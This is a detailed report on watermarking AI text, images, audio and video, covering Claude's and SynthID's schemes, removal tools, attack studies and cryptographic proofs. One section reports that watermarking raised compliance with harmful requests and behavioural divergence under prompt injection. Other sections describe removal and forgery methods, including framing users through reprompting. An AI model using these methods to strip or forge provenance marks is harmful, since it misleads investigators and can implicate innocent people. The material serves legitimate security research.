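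Anthropic offers its text detector only in a private preview, to eligible regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, and to some businesses that have to check their own marks. Goedecke expected repeated testing against a public detector, which this restriction prevents. The restriction also means that an ordinary person accused of using Claude can't run the test themselves.

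Goedecke also thought that EU demands for compatible watermarks would force developers to reveal methods that work only while they are secret. That worry seems overstated, because Google has already published SynthID-Text's method and only the key has to stay secret. Someone who tries to remove a watermark by paraphrasing the text also doesn't need to know the method or the key.

### The removal tools that followed

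Programmers released removal tools within days of Anthropic's announcement. *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (SC Media, 2026) reported on 13 August that one project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had more than 4,500 stars, which work like bookmarks or likes. By 19 August the project had passed 14,000 stars, according to *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools* (Stanciuc, 2026).

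Many of the tools mainly deleted hidden characters and file metadata, which does not affect Claude's text watermark because it has no hidden characters. SC Media reported that some developers, including Guillaume Meyer, who made the most popular tool, admitted that their software could not yet do the rewriting needed to remove a watermark based on word choice.

Meyer, a Paris entrepreneur, built the first version in about five hours. *Anthropic推出AI文本水印后，各类去水印工具开始涌现* (2026), a later article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, says the tool also rewrites text while keeping its meaning, but is not guaranteed to remove the watermark. The rewriting could well work, given how watermarks fared in the paraphrase experiments. But Anthropic had not released a detector at the time, so the tools' makers could not show that it did, and the tools' popularity is evidence only of demand for them.

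Some of that demand came from people who did not want to deceive anyone. Users worried that Claude would mark writing of their own that it had only translated or proofread, and a few told Business Insider that they had cancelled their subscriptions. Meyer said he supported labelling content but objected to a watermark that treats authorship as all or nothing. The criticism applies more to translation than to light proofreading, where the mark is unlikely to be detectable.

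凤凰网 also says that if a removal tool uses AI to rewrite the text, EU law may require its provider to mark the new version. A provider that complied would replace Claude's watermark with another, though someone running a model at home would be hard to regulate.

### Effects on refusals and tool use

Anthropic says its watermark has no practical effect on the quality or content of Claude's answers, and the Gemini trial supports this for ordinary conversation. But few people ask a chatbot for help with a crime, and someone who did might well give a thumbs-up to an answer the model should have refused. Average ratings from millions of users could therefore miss a change in how a model follows its safety rules.

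*Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) tested for such changes with a green-list watermark and one of Aaronson's type. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B gave more unsafe answers with a watermark, while Phi-3-Mini, which already refused often, refused even more. Larger models were less sensitive to the green-list watermark but more sensitive to the Aaronson type on safety measures. This counts against the idea that a watermark that preserves the average probabilities also preserves behaviour. Generating several watermarked answers and keeping the best restored the balance between safety and helpfulness, but this takes more computing.

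In September 2026 the company Lasso Security tested SynthID-Text, the scheme that Claude's watermark is based on. Lasso's *The Provenance Tax* compared models with and without the watermark, in its non-distortionary mode, and found changes in both refusals and tool use. Some of the largest changes came under prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that tries to override a model's instructions. With Gemma-3-27b, an open-weight Google model, the share of cases in which the marked and unmarked versions behaved differently rose from 6.0% to 23.5% under prompt injection, according to Blanco (2026) in *Watermarking IA*. In the worst result, the watermark raised compliance with harmful requests by 12.5 percentage points.

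Lasso Security also tested tool calls, in which a model picks a function for a computer to run and fills in the details. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reports in *Lasso* that six of seven models scored lower on one group of these tasks when watermarked. A changed word can do more harm in a tool call than in a chat, where writing "grey" for "overcast" does none, because an agent that writes the wrong account number might send money to a stranger.

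These results are compatible with SynthID-Text's mathematical guarantee, which holds on average over many keys, whereas a developer uses one particular key. Suppose a model is 90% likely to refuse a certain request. Averaged over all keys, the watermarked model is also 90% likely to refuse. But under one key it might refuse that exact wording almost every time, and under another it might almost always comply. An attacker who found a wording that worked could then reuse it with much more confidence.

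Anthropic defends the watermark by saying it acts only on choices where either word would be equally good, and is not applied where an exact answer is required. But the program works only from probabilities, which measure how unsure the model is, not how much the choice matters. When the model gives similar probabilities to refusing and complying, or to two account numbers, the watermark can affect the choice just as it can between "grey" and "overcast".

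Lasso Security sells products that protect AI systems, so it has an interest in finding such risks, and its results for Gemma don't establish how Claude behaves. The effects also varied with the model and the key, and some changes made models safer. Nová rightly cautions in *AI watermarky mohou měnit chování chatbotů* that a watermarked model is not automatically less safe. Because a watermark meant to help trace misuse could make a model easier to misuse, developers have good reason to run the safety tests on their own models with the watermark switched on and the key they intend to use.

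## Image, audio and video watermarks and the tests of them

A picture has far more room for a watermark than a paragraph of text. Even a small picture, 512 pixels square, contains 786,432 colour values, and a program can change most of them slightly without anyone noticing. The best image watermarks therefore survive cropping, compression and screenshots. But people trying to remove them have often succeeded, and recent attacks damage the picture less than older ones.

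### Two places to hide the mark

One design marks the finished picture. A developer trains two neural networks together: an encoder, which makes small changes to a picture, and a decoder, which looks for those changes. During training, software crops, compresses and recolours the pictures, and the networks adjust until the decoder can find the mark anyway. If x is the original picture, f(x) the marked one and τ an edit, the decoder should report a mark in τ(f(x)) but not in τ(x). The encoder also has to respect the limit

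d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε,

where d measures how different two pictures look and ε is the largest difference the developer accepts. A higher ε makes the mark harder to remove but easier to see.

The other design adds the watermark before the picture is generated. Many image generators are diffusion models, which begin with a grid of random numbers, called noise, and turn it into a picture step by step. The developer can use a secret key to choose starting numbers that look random but contain a pattern. To check a picture, the detector runs the steps backwards to estimate the starting noise, then looks for the pattern.

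In a simplified version, the key might set the sign, positive or negative, of each of 10,000 starting numbers. An unmarked picture would match the key in about 5,000 places by chance, with a standard deviation of 50. If the detector recovers only 60% of the signs correctly after heavy editing, it still finds 6,000 matches, 20 standard deviations above chance. Real schemes are more elaborate, but they also spread a weak signal over the whole picture.

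*MarkNull* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a third design, in which the developer retrains part of the generator so that every picture it produces contains a watermark.

A starting-noise mark doesn't have to lower a picture's quality, because nothing alters the picture afterwards. But Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) point out in *SynthID-Image* that such a mark depends on one generator, so a company with many models may need many detectors. They add that running a generator backwards is slow, and that choosing the noise can make a model's pictures less varied.

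### How SynthID marks images

For these reasons Google DeepMind chose the encoder design for SynthID, which lets one detector cover all of Google's image models. The decoder produces a score for whether a mark is present and a separate payload, which is a hidden number. In SynthID-O, the version for partner companies, the payload has 136 bits, easily enough to identify a model, a company or a user.

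Google DeepMind tested SynthID-O on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of edit that anyone can make on a phone or computer, such as rotating a picture, adding a filter or pasting text over it. With each edit at its harshest setting and an average false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector found 99.72% of the marks, compared with 83.37% for the best of seven rival watermarks. When the researchers combined several harsh edits, it found 98.06%, compared with 55.96% for the best rival. Human raters also noticed fewer flaws in pictures marked with SynthID-O than in pictures marked with any rival.

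The developer ran these tests on its own product, and they cover ordinary handling but not attacks. Some pictures, such as flat logos and nearly blank images, are also hard to mark invisibly, and Gowal and colleagues suggest leaving some of them unmarked.

Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that perfect security is impossible. They expect attackers to try to remove or forge watermarks using three main tools. Attackers can make tiny changes calculated to fool the decoder, build a substitute decoder to practise on, or have another AI model redraw the picture, which is called regeneration. Google DeepMind trained SynthID to withstand weak regeneration attacks. Against stronger ones, it aims to make removal too expensive to do on a large scale.

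The mark's security also depends on who can use the encoder and decoder. The risk is lowest if Google keeps both inside the company. A partner that can mark its own pictures has each picture with and without the mark, which makes an attack much easier. Anyone who could download the decoder could work out on their own computer how to fool it. Google can limit queries to a hosted decoder and improve it after an attack, but it can't improve the marks on pictures people have already published.

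When Gowal and colleagues wrote this, only trusted testers could use the checking service. A year later Google opened it to everyone. Users get answers but not the decoder, so opening the service is less risky than publishing the decoder. However, an attacker can now check whether an attempt to remove a watermark worked.

### Removal before 2025

Early removal experiments mostly used regeneration. Zhao and colleagues passed watermarked pictures through a second AI model, which rebuilt them without much of the faint detail that carried the watermark. According to Cao and colleagues, this method often blurs the pictures. Saberi and colleagues found that regeneration removed faint watermarks but not stronger ones. They removed the stronger ones by training a substitute detector and finding changes to the pictures that fooled it.

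A competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024 gave a better idea of what skilled attackers could do. It had two tracks, each with 300 watermarked pictures. In the first, contestants knew which watermarking methods the organisers had used, and in the second they knew nothing about the methods. The entry that won both tracks, described in *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025), removed 96.3% of the marks in the first and 95.7% in the second, so knowing the methods made little difference to the result.

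The pictures also stayed close to the originals. The winners' method for one of the known watermarks scored 0.82 on a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, up from 0.65 before they added steps to restore quality.

Ding et al. (2025), in *A Technical Report on “Erasing the Invisible”*, found that the top five teams in the contest removed marks from at least 89% of the pictures on average while keeping picture quality high. The fifth-placed entrant out of 65, whose method appears in *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025), removed an encoder-type mark from all 150 pictures that had it. Contestants had an advantage over an attacker facing a private detector, because they could submit their pictures for scoring up to five times a day.

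### UnMarker and ordinary image editors

UnMarker, published in 2025, was meant to remove any image watermark. It disturbs the fine patterns in an image's pixels and requires no knowledge of the watermarking method or access to a detector. Later tests have produced conflicting results about how well it works.

Goonatilake and Ateniese tested this removal method on 150 pictures with a starting-noise mark in *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026). It removed every mark and kept every picture within their limit for visible change. Cao and colleagues tried it on eight watermarks that carry hidden messages, including the same type of starting-noise mark. The detectors still read 91.8% of the message bits correctly on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

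Differences in settings probably explain some of the disagreement. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026), UnMarker did much better against one starting-noise mark when the attacker also cropped the picture, and a detector then found only 18% of the marks. UnMarker is also slow, taking Cao and colleagues more than 700 seconds per picture on a data-centre chip.

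The same paper on off-the-shelf models found that an attacker may not need a specialist tool. OpenAI's GPT-4o, used as an image editor, removed the mark more effectively than UnMarker without cropping, though UnMarker was better with cropping. OpenAI now adds SynthID to its own images, so someone who tried this with its current image editor would probably replace one watermark with another.

An attacker can remove a watermark by adding another. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) tested eight watermarks as removers against six others and found that a second mark often erases the first. Marks applied to finished pictures were vulnerable to a second application of the same method. A mark could also be replaced by accident when someone makes a picture with one company's tool and edits it with another's. The picture would still carry a mark, but an investigator might trace it to the wrong company.

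### Removing SynthID

Cao and colleagues also tested SynthID as Google deploys it. They made 20 pictures with Imagen 3, a Google image generator, ran nine removal attacks on them and asked Google's Gemini app whether each result had a watermark. They scored picture quality with their own combined measure, on which higher is better.

| Class of attack | Marks removed | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
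| Light regeneration | 0 of 20 | 4.07 |
| Heavier regeneration (three attacks) | 20 of 20 for each | 1.21 to 3.66 |
| Calculated small changes, including UnMarker (three attacks) | 20 of 20 for each | 2.86 to 3.45 |
| *MarkNull*'s two attacks | 20 of 20 for each | 3.70 and 3.87 |

SynthID completely withstood light regeneration, the kind of attack Google DeepMind had prepared for, but all the stronger attacks succeeded. *MarkNull*'s two attacks alter the compressed description of a picture that a diffusion model uses internally, and are meant to break the link between that description and the starting noise. The faster one takes half a second per picture, so computing time is no longer much of an obstacle.

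The test was small, so even an attack that worked on 20 out of 20 pictures could have a true success rate as low as about 86%. Gemini was also an unreliable judge, since journalists had found that it gave contradictory answers about SynthID. But random mistakes are unlikely to explain why it judged eight attacks successful every time and the ninth never. Google may have improved its decoder since, and repeating the test with the public detector would show whether that helped.

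### The traces that removal leaves

An attacker who wants a fake to pass as an ordinary photograph must remove the watermark without leaving detectable traces of the removal. Goonatilake and Ateniese trained separate detectors to recognise the output of six removal attacks. Each detector caught at least 99% of the processed pictures, with a false positive rate of about 1%. For five of the attacks, they then counted how many of 150 watermarked pictures passed each of three tests.

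| Attack | Mark removed | Close to the original | Escaped the trace detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnMarker | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| Light regeneration | 1 | 150 | 0 |
| Guided regeneration | 96 | 150 | 0 |
| Changing the estimated starting noise | 150 | 6 | 0 |
| Repainting small patches many times | 150 | 64 | 1 |

Only one picture in 750 passed all three. This is the best evidence that removing a watermark can still expose an attacker, but it applies only to attacks the defender already knows, because each detector was trained on examples of the attack it had to catch. Compressing the picture again, as many websites do, reduced detection of UnMarker to 70%.

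A false positive rate of 1% is also high, because a platform that checked a million genuine photographs would wrongly flag 10,000 of them for watermark removal. Goonatilake and Ateniese trained their detectors partly on pictures that had never had a watermark, so a positive result shows only that someone used a removal tool, not that the picture ever had a watermark. A propagandist could run such a tool on an opponent's genuine photograph to make it look suspicious.

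### Forging a mark on a picture

Such a propagandist could also forge a watermark. The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) describes two main classes of forgery against starting-noise marks. In an imprint attack, the forger transfers the mark from an AI picture to a genuine photograph. In a reprompting attack, the forger estimates the starting noise of somebody else's marked picture and uses that noise to generate a new picture. The new picture can show anything, because the mark is in the noise rather than the scene.

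Reprompting is a serious problem if watermarks identify users. Suppose a teacher posts an AI-made picture of a volcano for a class. A forger could reuse its noise to make a picture of a terrorist attack, and an investigator who trusted the watermark would trace the forgery to the teacher. *CSGuard* (2026) explains that the forger can do this with a publicly available diffusion model, without the original generator or any knowledge of the watermarking method.

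*Reject and Report* (2026) measured how often these forgeries work. For one starting-noise watermark with no extra defence, the detector accepted 75% to 96% of reprompted pictures, depending on the model, and 99% of imprinted ones. An earlier defence cut acceptance to between 1% and 17%. The paper's own defence accepted only 1.4% of reprompted pictures in one setting and raised an alarm for 94.3% of them, while accepting 99.6% of genuine marks. The alarm alerts investigators that somebody may be trying to frame a user. These defences look promising, but a forger who knows about them may find a way to defeat them.

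SynthID's encoder fits the mark to each picture, so a mark copied from one picture should not work on another. But *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025), which includes work done at Meta, presents an attack designed for this kind of watermark that needs only one marked picture to remove or forge the mark. Gowal and colleagues suggest that a developer could also store a fingerprint of every picture it generates and trust a mark only if the picture matches a stored fingerprint. This would stop most forgeries, but the developer would have to keep a very large database.

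As with signed records, a trivial AI edit can discredit a real photograph. Nobody has to forge a watermark, because Google's tools add a genuine one to the edited picture. Fact-checkers already allow for this in their wording. Full Fact's *Image of crowd doesn’t show last weekend’s Unite the Kingdom march* describes SynthID as a sign that Google's AI tools "either made or edited" a picture.

### Video and audio

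Cao and colleagues tested two research schemes that plant a watermark in a video generator's starting noise, using 20 short, low-resolution clips. After the lightest regeneration attack, at least 93% of the message bits could still be read correctly. *MarkNull*'s slower attack reduced this to about 50% for both schemes, no better than guessing. It also lowered a standard quality score from 0.66 to 0.57 for one scheme and from 0.62 to 0.55 for the other.

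Two other attacks pushed one scheme's score well below 50%, which is worse for the attacker than 50%. If a detector reads only 17% of the bits correctly, the other 83% are reversed, and the defender can recover most of the message by flipping every bit.

SynthID marks sound by making inaudible changes to the waveform. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the system treats a video's pictures and soundtrack separately, so Gemini can report a mark in ten seconds of the audio and none in the pictures. This helps when someone adds a cloned voice to real footage.

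There is much less evidence about how well audio marks resist attack. Gowal and colleagues describe the research on audio and video watermarks as sparse. They expect their analysis of threats to apply to audio, but their detection figures are only for images. A court or newsroom should therefore be more cautious about a voice recording with no mark than it would be if SynthID's 99.72% score covered audio.

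### SynthID in use

Google DeepMind announced SynthID in August 2023 for a limited group of customers. By May 2026, according to Rijo, it had marked more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio. OpenAI, Nvidia, the voice company ElevenLabs and the South Korean internet company Kakao had adopted it.

OpenAI had begun adding the marks before it announced them. Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, collected 2,000 pictures that people had posted on X as the work of OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 in the week after its launch, and ran 200 of them through OpenAI's checking page. The page found a mark in 36, all posted on or after 25 April, almost a month before the announcement. These were 65% of the 55 checked pictures from 25 April onward, the last four days covered. Some of the rest may have been made before OpenAI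 began adding marks, so this is not a fair measure of how many marks survive posting.

A clearer success came in July 2026, when a fake picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread on Reddit and X. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) reported that the fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID mark in it. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* said the mark had survived screenshots on several platforms. The first screenshot would have removed a signed record. Whoever made the picture had apparently not tried to remove the mark, and many people who spread fakes probably won't try to either.

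People can also check for SynthID by asking Gemini, but its answers have sometimes been inconsistent. The Intercept (2026) asked it about a doctored photograph that the White House had posted on X. Gemini first answered that the picture contained signs of Google's AI tools, but in a later test it answered that Google's AI had not made the picture. *Warning* (Schenk, 2026), an article for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, found that Gemini appeared to mix up results within a single chat and contradicted itself about the same video file. In that case, the fault may lie in how the chatbot reports results and not in the watermark.

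On 7 October 2026 Google opened SynthID Detector, a separate website, to users worldwide. It checks images, video and audio (GadgetBond, *Google opens SynthID Detector to everyone*, 2026). It detects marks from OpenAI and Nvidia as well as Google, and can show which part of a picture carries the mark (Voss, *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content*, 2026), which would help viewers who suspect a minor edit. Google's services were already handling more than a million checks a day.

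Two weeks later, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that the detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who had posted them denied it. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

The denials don't prove that the detector was wrong, because a member of a politician's staff could have used an AI tool to tidy up a photograph without mentioning it. But Google's decision to change the detector suggests that it accepted there was a problem. Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate. At a million checks a day, if half of the files had no mark, even a detector that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of those would produce 500 false alarms every day.

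Ali's test could easily have missed this kind of error. OpenAI's checker flagged none of 200 real photographs, but with so few photographs the actual false positive rate could be as high as 1.8%. The photographs were uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014, before phones and editing programs had generative AI features, whereas politicians' pictures in 2026 are much more likely to have passed through such software.

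### What an unflagged picture tells the viewer

Voss notes that SynthID Detector finds nothing in pictures from companies outside the partnership, which include most makers of open-weight generators. An invented example shows how much this matters. Of 1,000,000 pictures online, 300,000 are AI-made, and half of those come from models that add a mark. The detector finds 95% of the marks and wrongly flags 0.1% of unmarked pictures:

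- It flags 142,500 of the 150,000 marked pictures and misses 7,500.
- It wrongly finds a mark in 850 of the 850,000 unmarked pictures. Of these, 700 are real photographs and 150 are AI-made pictures from models that add no mark.
- It leaves 856,650 pictures unflagged, of which 157,350 are AI-made.

More than 99% of the flagged pictures are AI-made, so a flag is strong evidence of AI origin. The lack of a flag is only mildly reassuring, because it lowers the chance that a picture is AI-made from 30% to about 18%.

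A better detector would hardly change this. If it found every mark and flagged nothing else, 17.6% of the unflagged pictures would still be AI-made. If models that add marks produced 90% of the AI pictures instead of half, the original detector would lower the share to about 6%.

For pictures with no mark, a fact-checker can use classifiers that look for other signs of AI generation. Ali ran four of them on the same 200 AI pictures and 200 real photographs. When at least two had to agree, they caught 89% of the AI pictures and wrongly flagged 2% of the real ones. If these rates held for the unflagged pictures in the example, the classifiers would catch about 140,000 AI pictures and wrongly flag about 14,000 real photographs.

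## Whether a watermark can resist removal and forgery in principle

The attacks on text and image watermarks described so far each defeated particular designs, and developers can respond with better ones. Cryptographers have asked whether any design could withstand every attack. They have proved limits on what watermarks can do, but have also designed watermarks that provably resist certain kinds of attacker.

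### Four desirable properties

An ideal watermark would have four properties:

- It is undetectable. Without the key, nobody with realistic computing power can distinguish the marked model from the original, however many questions they ask.
- It is robust, so the detector still finds it after someone edits the content.
- It is unforgeable. Without the key, nobody can put the mark on content that the model didn't produce.
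- It is publicly checkable, so anyone can run the detector.

The definition of undetectability comes from *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) and is stricter than SynthID-Text's guarantee, which holds on average over many keys. An undetectable watermark couldn't noticeably change how often a model refuses requests, even under the one key the developer uses, because otherwise anyone could detect the mark by counting refusals.

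Unforgeability is also a stricter requirement than a low false positive rate. Older proofs guaranteed only "soundness", meaning text written independently of the key almost never triggers the detector. Soundness protects a student who writes an essay alone but, as Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026) point out in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, not a company whose model's watermarked answers have been studied by a forger.

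### Robustness against forgery

As in the earlier vaccine example, a robust mark can survive an edit that reverses the meaning. Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, call this piggyback spoofing. In one marked text, they changed Alan Turing's birth year from the correct 1912 to 1950, his nationality from British to American, and a few other details. The detector's score stayed at 5.98. They also had GPT-4 make many marked passages false by changing fewer than three words in each. About 94% still scored above the detection threshold, and most of those they checked by hand read fluently.

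A digital signature has the opposite weakness, because any edit invalidates it. No single signal can both survive an edit and reveal it.

Lin and colleagues deal with this conflict partly by counting a text as a forgery only if it is far from everything the model wrote, so the false Turing biography would not be one. They also add a property called recoverability, which lets the detector reconstruct the model's original passage. A reader could then see that the model wrote 1912 and that somebody else changed it.

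Another solution is to use two marks. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) combines a robust mark with a fragile one that depends on all the preceding text, so changing one word disrupts the fragile mark from there on. If the detector finds only the robust mark, it reports tampering. The method caught 89.5% to 100% of altered texts with a 1% false alarm rate. A change in the last few words is harder to catch because it leaves most of the fragile mark intact.

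Defences against forgery can make removal easier. A developer might switch between several keys so that a forger can't learn which words any one key makes more likely. In Pang and colleagues' tests on a green-list watermark, this reduced a forger's success rate from 91% with one key to 13% with three, and almost to zero with more than seven. But an attacker who asks the same question many times can roughly average out the keys' effects, recover the model's ordinary word probabilities and use them to pick words without the mark. This removed the mark in 36% of cases with three keys and in over 97% with more than seven.

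### What a public detector gives away

Pang and colleagues measured how much a public detector helps an attacker. They built a text one word at a time, used the detector to score several candidates for each word, and favoured those with low scores. This removed a green-list watermark every time and took an average of 2.4 queries per word, or fewer than 500 for a 200-word answer. When they favoured high-scoring words instead, they forged the watermark in 98% of attempts.

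Pang and colleagues stopped the forgeries by adding noise to the detector's score. The noise is calculated from the text and a secret key, so submitting the same text again gives the same noise and an attacker can't average it away. The detector's accuracy fell by only one percentage point. The defence works less well against removal, because even choosing nearly at random among plausible words weakens the mark. They therefore also recommend limiting queries and verifying users' identities, which would make the detector less public.

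Their attack relied on a numerical score. A detector that answers only yes or no would give away less.

### The random-walk theorem

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that, under two assumptions, no watermark can be strong. A strong watermark is one that nobody with limited computing power can remove without making the content significantly worse. A weak watermark only has to survive a specified set of edits.

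Their argument depends on what an attacker needs. A student with a marked essay doesn't have to preserve its meaning, because any unmarked essay that would get the same grade is good enough. The assumptions are:

1. The attacker can judge whether a new version is at least as good as the original.
2. The attacker can make small random changes that have some chance of preserving quality, and a practical number of these changes is enough to turn the original into a more or less random choice from all the good answers.

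The attacker changes a few words at random, keeps the new version if it is good enough, and repeats. As with shuffling a pack of cards, one round leaves much of the original in place, but after enough rounds the essay has no connection with the one the model wrote. The attacker never used the key, so the final essay has no connection with the key either, and the detector is no more likely to flag it than any other unmarked text.

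If the false positive rate is f, the attack can succeed with probability close to 1 − f, the highest any attack could achieve. The number of changes needed depends on how quickly the "shuffling" works, which the theorem doesn't specify.

The second assumption is therefore the most open to challenge, and Zhang and colleagues call it "more subtle" than the first. In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, a language model could nearly always tell which of two original answers an edited text had come from, so the edited texts were far from fully shuffled.

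But an attacker doesn't need a full shuffle. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the average score for a green-list watermark fell from 6.2 to 1.6, below the usual threshold of 4, even though the texts probably still carried some trace of their origin. Slow shuffling weakens the claim that removal is inevitable, but it doesn't show that any particular watermark is safe.

The first assumption should become easier to satisfy as models get better at judging text. Zhang and colleagues expect progress to help attackers in another way. If a prompt has a million good answers, an attacker could add an arbitrary arithmetical condition that only about one text in a million meets. A model capable of following that instruction would have roughly one good answer left, so it could not embed a watermark by choosing among good answers. The models of 2023 could not follow such instructions.

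*The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on watermarks that hide a string of secret bits in a model's random choices. The limit doesn't depend on the attacker's ability to judge quality. If edits flip each bit with a probability of one half, the result is random noise, and a detector that flagged it would also flag noise that never carried a watermark. So no such watermark can reliably survive changes to more than half of its bits. For a code with q symbols instead of two, the limit is 1 − 1/q, or 75% for four symbols.

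Simple edits can be enough to reach the limit. For one recent image watermark, cropping and resizing a picture flipped about half of the hidden bits, and the picture still looked fine.

### A ceiling on every detector

Another limit applies to any program that tries to distinguish AI text from human text, with or without a watermark. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that

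AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human text. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the two kinds of text differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For example, if 30% of AI essays and 10% of human essays contain the word "moreover", TV is at least 0.2.

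A detector that wrongly flags a share x of human texts can correctly flag at most x + TV of the AI texts, capped at 100%. Averaging this limit over all values of x gives the formula. The 1/2 is what guessing achieves, TV is what the difference between the texts could add, and subtracting TV²/2 removes the part that would exceed 100%.

If the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text is 0.2, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, which is not much better than guessing. To catch 90% of AI texts while flagging only 1% of human ones, a detector needs a TV of at least 0.89.

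Sadasivan and colleagues expect TV to fall as models get better at imitating people. But a watermark makes a model's text differ from human text in a way the key reveals, so TV can be close to 1, where the bound hardly limits the detector. The bound therefore mainly limits classifiers that look for unmarked AI text. It also limits watermark detectors once a paraphrase has removed most of the difference.

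Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a detector can examine more text. As the number of samples from the same source grows, the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text approaches 1 exponentially fast. Suppose 60% of a model's sentences have some feature and 40% of a person's do. For one sentence, TV is 0.2 and the ceiling on AUROC is 0.68. For 25 sentences, TV is about 0.69 and the ceiling is 0.95, and for 100 sentences, TV is about 0.96 and the ceiling is 0.999.

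This reply is correct, but the calculation assumes that the sentences are independent and that one source wrote them all. Neither assumption holds for an essay in which a student has mixed their own paragraphs with a chatbot's. A social media post may also be only one sentence long.

### Watermarks with security proofs

None of these results rules out a weak watermark. Christ and colleagues designed the first undetectable watermark for language models. The model writes normally until its word choices have used enough randomness, and the watermarking program then uses that text and the key to steer later choices. Ten choices between two equally likely words, for example, supply ten bits of randomness. If the program started too early, someone could ask the same question repeatedly and notice that one answer came up too often. An undetectable watermark therefore cannot mark a short or predictable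 answer.

The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on them. But the detector needs an unbroken stretch of the original text. An attacker can ask the model to put an emoji between every two words and then delete the emojis, which leaves no such stretch.

Christ and colleagues also proved that anyone can avoid an undetectable mark if the model lets users supply the start of its answer. The attacker keeps only the first word of an answer, supplies it as the start of the answer in a new request, keeps the next word the model adds, and so on. The mark can't noticeably affect the first word the model generates for any request, so the assembled text is unmarked. At GPT-4's prices in 2023, this would have raised the cost of an 8,000-token answer from $0.48 to about $960.

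Christ and Gunn's *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024) made undetectable marks more robust. An error-correcting code adds structure to a message so that it can survive some damage. A pseudorandom code hides that structure from anyone without the key, and the model uses the code's output in place of random numbers. The structure is a set of secret checks, each requiring a few particular bits to add up to an even number. The detector counts how many checks hold.

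Suppose each check covers five bits and 20% of bits get flipped at random. The chance that a check still holds is 1/2 + 0.6^5/2, or about 54%, compared with 50% in unrelated text. With 10,000 checks, about 5,390 would hold instead of 5,000, nearly eight standard deviations above chance. Longer checks are harder for an attacker to discover, but errors break them more easily.

Christ and Gunn's watermark survives cropping, random substitutions and random deletions, but a real attacker doesn't choose edits at random. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (Alrabiah et al., 2024) strengthens the pseudorandom codes behind it to withstand attackers who can study marked outputs and query the detector. The paper also proves that every robust, undetectable watermark has to contain a pseudorandom code in some form, so weaknesses in these codes matter for the whole approach.

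*Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to hide a digital signature in text so that anyone can check the mark without being able to forge it. The program signs one passage with a private key, then chooses the words that follow so that they encode the signature. Anyone with the public key can verify the signature, but editing the signed passage makes verification fail.

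Lin and colleagues combined these ideas in the first undetectable watermark that is robust, unforgeable and recoverable. It divides the text into blocks and embeds in each block a signature of the previous one. The signature covers a hash that reveals whether two blocks are close, so it remains valid after a limited number of substitutions. The proof doesn't cover insertions, and one extra word can misalign every later block.

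| Watermark | Edits it survives | Proved protection against forgery | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christ and colleagues | Cropping, if a long enough stretch stays intact | None | Key holder |
| Christ and Gunn | Cropping, random substitutions and deletions | Only in an extra check that doesn't tolerate edits | Key holder; anyone can run the extra check |
| Fairoze and colleagues | Edits that leave a long enough stretch intact | Yes | Anyone |
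| Lin and colleagues | Limited substitutions | Yes, for text far from the model's answers | Key holder or anyone, depending on the version |

Lin and colleagues' watermark tolerates a smaller share of substitutions in the version anyone can check than in the secret-key version. For images, *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) uses pseudorandom codes to protect watermarks from removal by attackers who can send pictures to the detector in batches.

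### What the proofs take for granted

The proofs for pseudorandom codes need stronger assumptions than the existence of one-way functions. The main one is that a problem called learning parity with noise (LPN) is hard. Suppose someone has a secret string of bits and publishes thousands of clues. Each clue specifies some of the bits by position and whether their sum is odd or even, but a tenth of the odd-or-even answers are wrong. The assumption is that nobody can distinguish these answers from coin flips in a reasonable time.

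Christ and Gunn rely on either a strong version of this assumption, which covers attackers with far more computing time than usual, or the ordinary version plus a second assumption called planted XOR. Planted XOR is the assumption that nobody can find a secret check hidden in otherwise random data. In *New constructions of pseudorandom codes* (2024), Ghentiyala and Guruswami considered these assumptions relatively strong and looked for alternatives. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) relies instead on a newer conjecture, which researchers have had less time to attack.

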